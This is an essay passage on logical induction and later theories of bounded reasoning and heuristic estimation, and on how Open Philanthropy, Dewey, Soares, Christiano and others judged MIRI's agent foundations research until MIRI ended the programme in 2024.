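Logical inductors give unreliable advice about actions that an agent is certain not to take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids this problem by not assigning probabilities to sentences and judging an agent only by the rewards it actually receives.

Their agent faces a sequence of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis's recommendations. It may continue to reject them only if the total reward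 from those tests falls further and further below the total promised.

Suppose that in each round an agent chooses between a certain 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain 1/2 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it was about to take and would then prefer the other one, which is a contradiction. Under the new criterion, one hypothesis recommends the certain option and promises 1/2. That option always pays the promised amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some point on the agent's estimates are at least 1/2. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking the certain option in almost every round. The argument never depends on what the other option would have paid.

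Such agents can be built with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth, and the winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. So that every hypothesis gets retried, the auctioneer gives out small allowances, for instance 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the total given out in round n is only about 1.64/n, so the agent's average overestimate shrinks to zero. The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses and avoids the search for a fixed point that logical induction requires.

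Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that two such agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A hypothesis that recommends defection may predict a higher reward than cooperation gives, but the prediction fails if the other agent also defects whenever the first one tests the hypothesis. The theorem doesn't show that cooperation is likely, because the agents can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone.

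These results also hold only in the limit, and the agents care only about the current round's reward. The theory doesn't replace logical induction, because it doesn't make an agent's estimates obey the laws of probability. The paper leaves open whether a stronger version could do so, and conjectures that a logical inductor combined with some randomness could be used to build such an agent as the theory describes.

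### Bets that no proof settles

A logical inductor's deductive process works within a chosen theory, such as Peano arithmetic. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, objected that this does not explain why anyone should trust that theory. They would prefer the theory to earn trust by making money in the market.

They also complained that logical induction ignores the relationship between "some number has property X" and claims about particular numbers. This is partly too strong, because Peano arithmetic proves that if 7 has the property then some number does, so the limiting price of "some number has property X" is at least that of "7 has property X". But the limiting price of "some number has property X" can be higher than the value that the limiting prices of "one of the first n numbers has property X" approach as n grows.

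Their alternative settles bets with a game. The holder of a share in "some number has property X" may exchange it for a share in "one of these numbers has property X", for any finite list the holder chooses. If the share is in "every number has property X", the opponent chooses the list, and the holder must exchange the share for one in "all of these numbers have property X". The exchanges continue until a computer can check the remaining claim, and the share then pays $1 if the claim is true.

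One example is the claim that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. If the opponent names one million, the holder can answer with 1,000,037 and 1,000,039. If there are infinitely many such pairs, a simple search will always find an answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proved that whenever some program can win the game against every opposing program, the price of the claim converges to $1. This holds whether or not Peano arithmetic can prove the claim, whereas a logical inductor's price for an undecided sentence converges to less than $1.

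However, for some truths, no program can win the game. One obvious truth of this kind is that for every computer program, there is a time limit such that the program either halts within it or never halts. Peano arithmetic proves this, so a logical inductor's price for it converges to $1. But to win the game, the holder would have to calculate such a time limit for any program the opponent names, which would solve the halting problem. The new theorem therefore guarantees only that this sentence's price converges to something. The same paper shows that no computable payment rule can approach $1 for all truths and $0 for all falsehoods once sentences alternate "some" and "every" four times, so no such rule could avoid the difficulty entirely.

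### Estimates from arguments

A trader in a logical inductor gains influence through its past profits, whatever the reasoning behind its bets. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, has looked for a method that responds to the reasoning itself. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls such a method a heuristic estimator. It would be an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, which may be weaker than proofs, and returns a best guess.

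Their main example is again pairs of primes. A random number below a million is prime with probability roughly 1/13.8. If nothing is known about how "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are related, the default is to treat them as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about 5,200 pairs. Further arguments can change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the default is also about 5,200 pairs, but the argument that one of the two numbers is always even reduces this to a single pair, 2 and 3.

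A logical inductor might come to rely on the same multiplication rule, but only after traders who use it had made money. A heuristic estimator would use it from the start. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have, and knew of no estimator that had them all. Among other things, it should respect proofs, and its answer should not depend on the order or repetition of arguments. Ignoring order and repetition would remove one source of trolling, but Christiano and colleagues expect that even valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse, so a selective speaker could still mislead the estimator.

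*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Suppose it must estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit averages 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true sum, 78. Before the estimator is given the first proof, the expected value it assigns to its next estimate should be 90. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit, but a heuristic estimator would need it at every stage.

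An estimator could satisfy this rule by cheating, for example by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case. The paper therefore also considers a stricter test, which requires the errors to average zero over a whole range of problems, even after weighting them by other simple predictions. It applies this test to the basic task of estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables. For this task, it shows that computing an accurate estimator of a natural linear form is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Approximate accuracy is achievable under some assumptions, but the paper leaves the general case open.

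## How funders and researchers judged its value for AI alignment

MIRI worked on logical induction hoping to make advanced AI safer. Critch (2016) presented the theory as work towards that goal in *Logical induction progress in AI alignment*, at a conference for effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. The algorithm had no practical use, so funders had to guess whether the ideas behind it would matter later. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with ties to effective altruism, published its reasoning on this question in unusual detail.

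### Four grants and a bet

Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite "strong reservations" about its research. MIRI had sent in five recent results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano, reviewed the written papers. MIRI had not yet written up one of the results, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it.

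Reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that such work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave a smaller sum partly because few people were qualified to judge the work, which made it unsure of its assessment, and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early on.

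Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had expected a cool reception, giving one of the papers on logical uncertainty an 8% chance of impressing outside reviewers. He valued it and a companion paper mainly as steps towards logical induction. One paper dealt with learning from logical relations between sentences, and the other with learning from how often similar sentences had turned out true. The obvious way to achieve one kind of learning ruled out the other, but logical induction combined them. The 2016 verdict therefore applies more to the preliminary work than to the final theory.

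Early praise for the final theory did not persuade Gregory Lewis, a critic within the effective altruism movement. He remarked in 2016 that the people blogging about it were former MIRI staff or others under MIRI's influence. He meant Yuan, who he believed had worked for MIRI, and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist. Soares replied that as far as he knew MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, and Lewis apologised if he had overstated the connection. Lewis also bet Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same movement, $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable. The money would go to a charity chosen by the winner.

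The next review came in October 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend, and the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for renewing its support for MIRI earlier than expected and increasing the amount. First, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Second, Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial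 chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

Lewis lost the bet, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity. Lewis took some comfort in thinking MIRI was doing better than he had believed. But the bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, which had changed largely because of one reviewer.

That review is good evidence only that Open Philanthropy had found a researcher who was more excited about MIRI's technical work than any comparably qualified researcher it had found before. Open Philanthropy did not give the reviewer's name or arguments, so outsiders can't check whether the praise was independent, which was Lewis's original worry. A funder that keeps looking for an enthusiast is also likely to find one eventually. If each suitable expert had a 10% chance of liking the work whatever its merits, a funder who asked ten of them would have a 65% chance of finding at least one who did. Open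 Philanthropy did not say how many it had asked. An expert can also admire a theorem without showing that it will help with alignment, and the other advisers remained largely unconvinced that it would.

Later grants add little evidence about how funders judged logical induction. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes a further grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee on effective altruism grants. It gave another $7,703,750 in 2020. But MIRI shifted its main focus between 2017 and 2020 from agent foundations to more engineering-heavy alignment research, so the larger sums don't show growing confidence in logical induction.

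### Dewey's estimate

Logical induction was part of highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of MIRI's agent foundations research that sought a complete, principled account of reasoning and decision-making. Earlier in 2017, Dewey had published a personal assessment of HRAD after he and others spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for it.

The argument for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) that Dewey found most convincing starts from the claim that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. On this argument, designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic, so they should work out such an account before building the system. Dewey agreed that the stakes were high and that existing theories were unsatisfying, but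 he doubted whether HRAD would produce an account that anyone could use.

He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI systems at about 25%. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest examples were Solomonoff's ideal predictor and AIXI, which extends it to an agent that chooses actions. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more than that for HRAD. Engineers would also have to approximate any HRAD theory to run it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

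Dewey also expected a promising approach to have won more support among AI researchers. He considered whether they had overlooked HRAD because MIRI worked outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed something like this had happened to MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was good philosophy although few academics advocated it. But the reviewers of the HRAD papers had mostly described them accurately, and academics had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify an AI's values. A critic objected that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had a machine learning background or favoured alignment methods based on machine learning, and might share a blind spot. One reply was that Christiano had started out with MIRI's approach and knew it better than almost anyone outside the organisation.

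Given these doubts, Dewey thought there was about a 20% chance that mature HRAD work would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% if they did a reasonable amount of other research. In effect, he thought that other methods would make HRAD unnecessary in about half of the cases where it could help.

His main alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this fitted existing AI research and did not require a perfect copy of human judgment. Even a system with only a rough idea of what people want would know that they object to being killed, and it could ask for guidance in unfamiliar situations. If the lack of a deeper theory caused problems, he expected some of them to appear in earlier, weaker systems, while there was still time to respond. He was not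 certain, and named logical uncertainty as one part of HRAD that might prove necessary for reliability.

Even at 10%, Dewey was keen to fund some HRAD work, because few other researchers or funders would support it. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the approach deserved more support, and was ambivalent about funding MIRI's growth.

### What a theory of reasoning is for

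Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary but disputed the comparison with AIXI. He thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. Logical uncertainty was different because the field lacked a good theory of it, and any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it. Machine learning researchers already use Bayesian theory to justify and evaluate their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

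*Embedded Agency* (2019), a later introduction to MIRI's open problems, contrasts real-world AI systems with a video game player who can hold the whole game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he has no logical uncertainty about it.

Soares also thought that some early design choices would be hard to undo. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He worried that developers who lacked a theory would have to make many key decisions by guesswork. He did not expect safe AI to need proofs of perfection, and he thought most serious design flaws would simply stop a system from working.

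Dewey asked for an example of a failure that some HRAD topic would prevent. MIRI answered that individual research problems rarely match individual failures. For instance, a better understanding of how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take might help developers deal with several problems at once, including deception and unstable goals. This is a reasonable defence of basic science, but it makes the value of HRAD hard to test, because no particular success or failure would count strongly for or against it. The analogy with Bayesian theory also depends on finding practical approximations, which Dewey had already identified as a weak point.

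Christiano made a different criticism in the same discussion, arguing that logical inductors have reliability problems much like those of machine learning systems, so MIRI would have to solve these problems too or find another theory of induction. For instance, the logical induction criterion allows any finite number of mistakes, and an important decision might depend on one of them. Similarly, a machine learning system can perform well throughout training and then fail in a new situation.

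Christiano expected the most promising remedies to work for both. Examples were inspecting the hypotheses inside a system and searching for inputs that make it fail. He therefore favoured research on the shared difficulties over research on logical uncertainty itself. Another participant drew the opposite conclusion about Solomonoff's theory, arguing that an ideal with such flaws should be replaced with a better one rather than patched.

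Both sides of this exchange treat logical induction as a candidate model of good reasoning. *My take on agent foundations*, a 2018 forum post, argues that the criterion is the important part and that the slow algorithm matters only as proof that the criterion can be met. It calls it a misconception that MIRI wanted to build an AI with a "logical induction module". The post predicts that a well-designed advanced AI would satisfy the criterion but work quite differently from the 2016 algorithm. It also suggests that researchers could use the criterion to verify that a system will not stay stuck in a mistaken pattern of reasoning forever.

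A commenter disagreed with the emphasis on verification, arguing that rocket engineers need calculus and orbital mechanics mainly to know what they are doing, and only secondarily to check the finished design. The commenter's view is more defensible, because the logical induction criterion concerns an infinite future, so no finite record of a system's behaviour could show whether the system meets it.

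### MIRI ends the programme

In June 2024, MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant (MIRI, 2024). Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that this type of work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI still praised the team for "some stellar work". It had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. By then MIRI was concentrating on persuading policymakers and the public to halt frontier AI development.

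This decision brought MIRI's leaders closer to the view that Open Philanthropy's advisers had taken in 2016. MIRI did not retract any result or say that the research had been a mistake. In the comments under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), a commenter speaking for MIRI said that its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but the commenter personally considered the field's existence a net benefit.

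Other commenters questioned the decision. One asked why an organisation that wanted to pause AI development would drop research that a pause would give people time to finish. Another thought this kind of theory should be ready for a period when AI systems could speed up alignment research. Supporters set up a new organisation, AFFINE, to house several former team members, but it raised relatively little money.

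Demski continued the research independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he said his main question was when one intelligence can trust another, including a future version of itself that it can't predict in detail. Logical inductors' trust in their own future beliefs is a special case of such trust. An agent that can change its own program needs this trust to preserve the properties that matter for safety. He also said MIRI's secrecy had left him somewhat burned out and had probably slowed the research.

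Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that he obtained funding for 2025 and 2026 and wrote papers for two meetings of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. The 2024 paper treated self-modification as a separate kind of action whose effects are known with certainty. In the 2025 paper, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, a change he considered an incremental improvement.

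### Influence on theory and use in practice

Opinions on the programme's value still differed widely after it ended. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), someone asked which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded and how anyone could tell. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. The employee gave no examples, and MIRI was asking for donations at the time. In another discussion of alignment research, one participant thought logical induction had roughly as much value for alignment as random philosophy, but expected most people to disagree.

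How researchers have used the theory is more useful evidence. In *Math for AI safety*, Lionel Levine discusses it in connection with AI agents that can read each other's programs. One such agent, FairBot, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates with a copy of itself, and no opponent can exploit it. But an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may have to act before it finds a proof either way. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the sentence "my opponent will cooperate" and revise it as proofs arrive.

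This is a natural application, although Levine describes a mathematical model, not a working agent. The open problem he poses there is how long proofs of cooperation must be, which logical induction doesn't address. Elsewhere he recommends condensation, Eisenstat's later theory of how an agent forms concepts, so the influence of MIRI's former researchers extends beyond logical induction.

A participant in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, has proposed using logical induction to study preferences. The order in which the algorithm lists its traders can affect an agent's choices. For example, an agent offered $5 or $10 may keep taking the $5 because influential early traders predict that taking the $10 would go badly, so it never finds out that they are wrong. Garrabrant had presented this as a flaw in agents based on logical inductors, but the new proposal treats the order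 of traders as a possible model of the agent's preferences.

The same researcher called the criterion "total overkill" as a model of limited reasoners. A trader can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so for large enough n, a logical inductor must price that digit correctly by day n. A sensible person without time for the calculation would give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. The researcher suggested requiring the market to withstand only simple traders, but had not found a principled way to do so.

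There is much less evidence about real AI systems. One critic argued that agent foundations research had persistently failed to connect its ideal models to existing systems. A defender replied with a prediction that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at the kind of prediction Solomonoff's theory describes, and reported that a test had apparently confirmed it. The defender also cited work by Peter Bloem that apparently found that training a model on a similar artificial task improved its later predictions of text. These results bear on Solomonoff's theory, and the defender called the connection very loose. Neither result tests whether a language model's probabilities for unproved mathematical statements behave like a logical inductor's prices.

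Developers have so far built AI in a way closer to what Dewey expected. Levine describes chat assistants as text predictors that developers train further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. He also writes that even the engineers who design these systems often can't understand how they think, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. Soares had wanted a theory of reasoning to prevent this kind of ignorance, but no one in these debates has cited a deployed AI system that runs a logical inductor or was designed or tested using the logical induction criterion.
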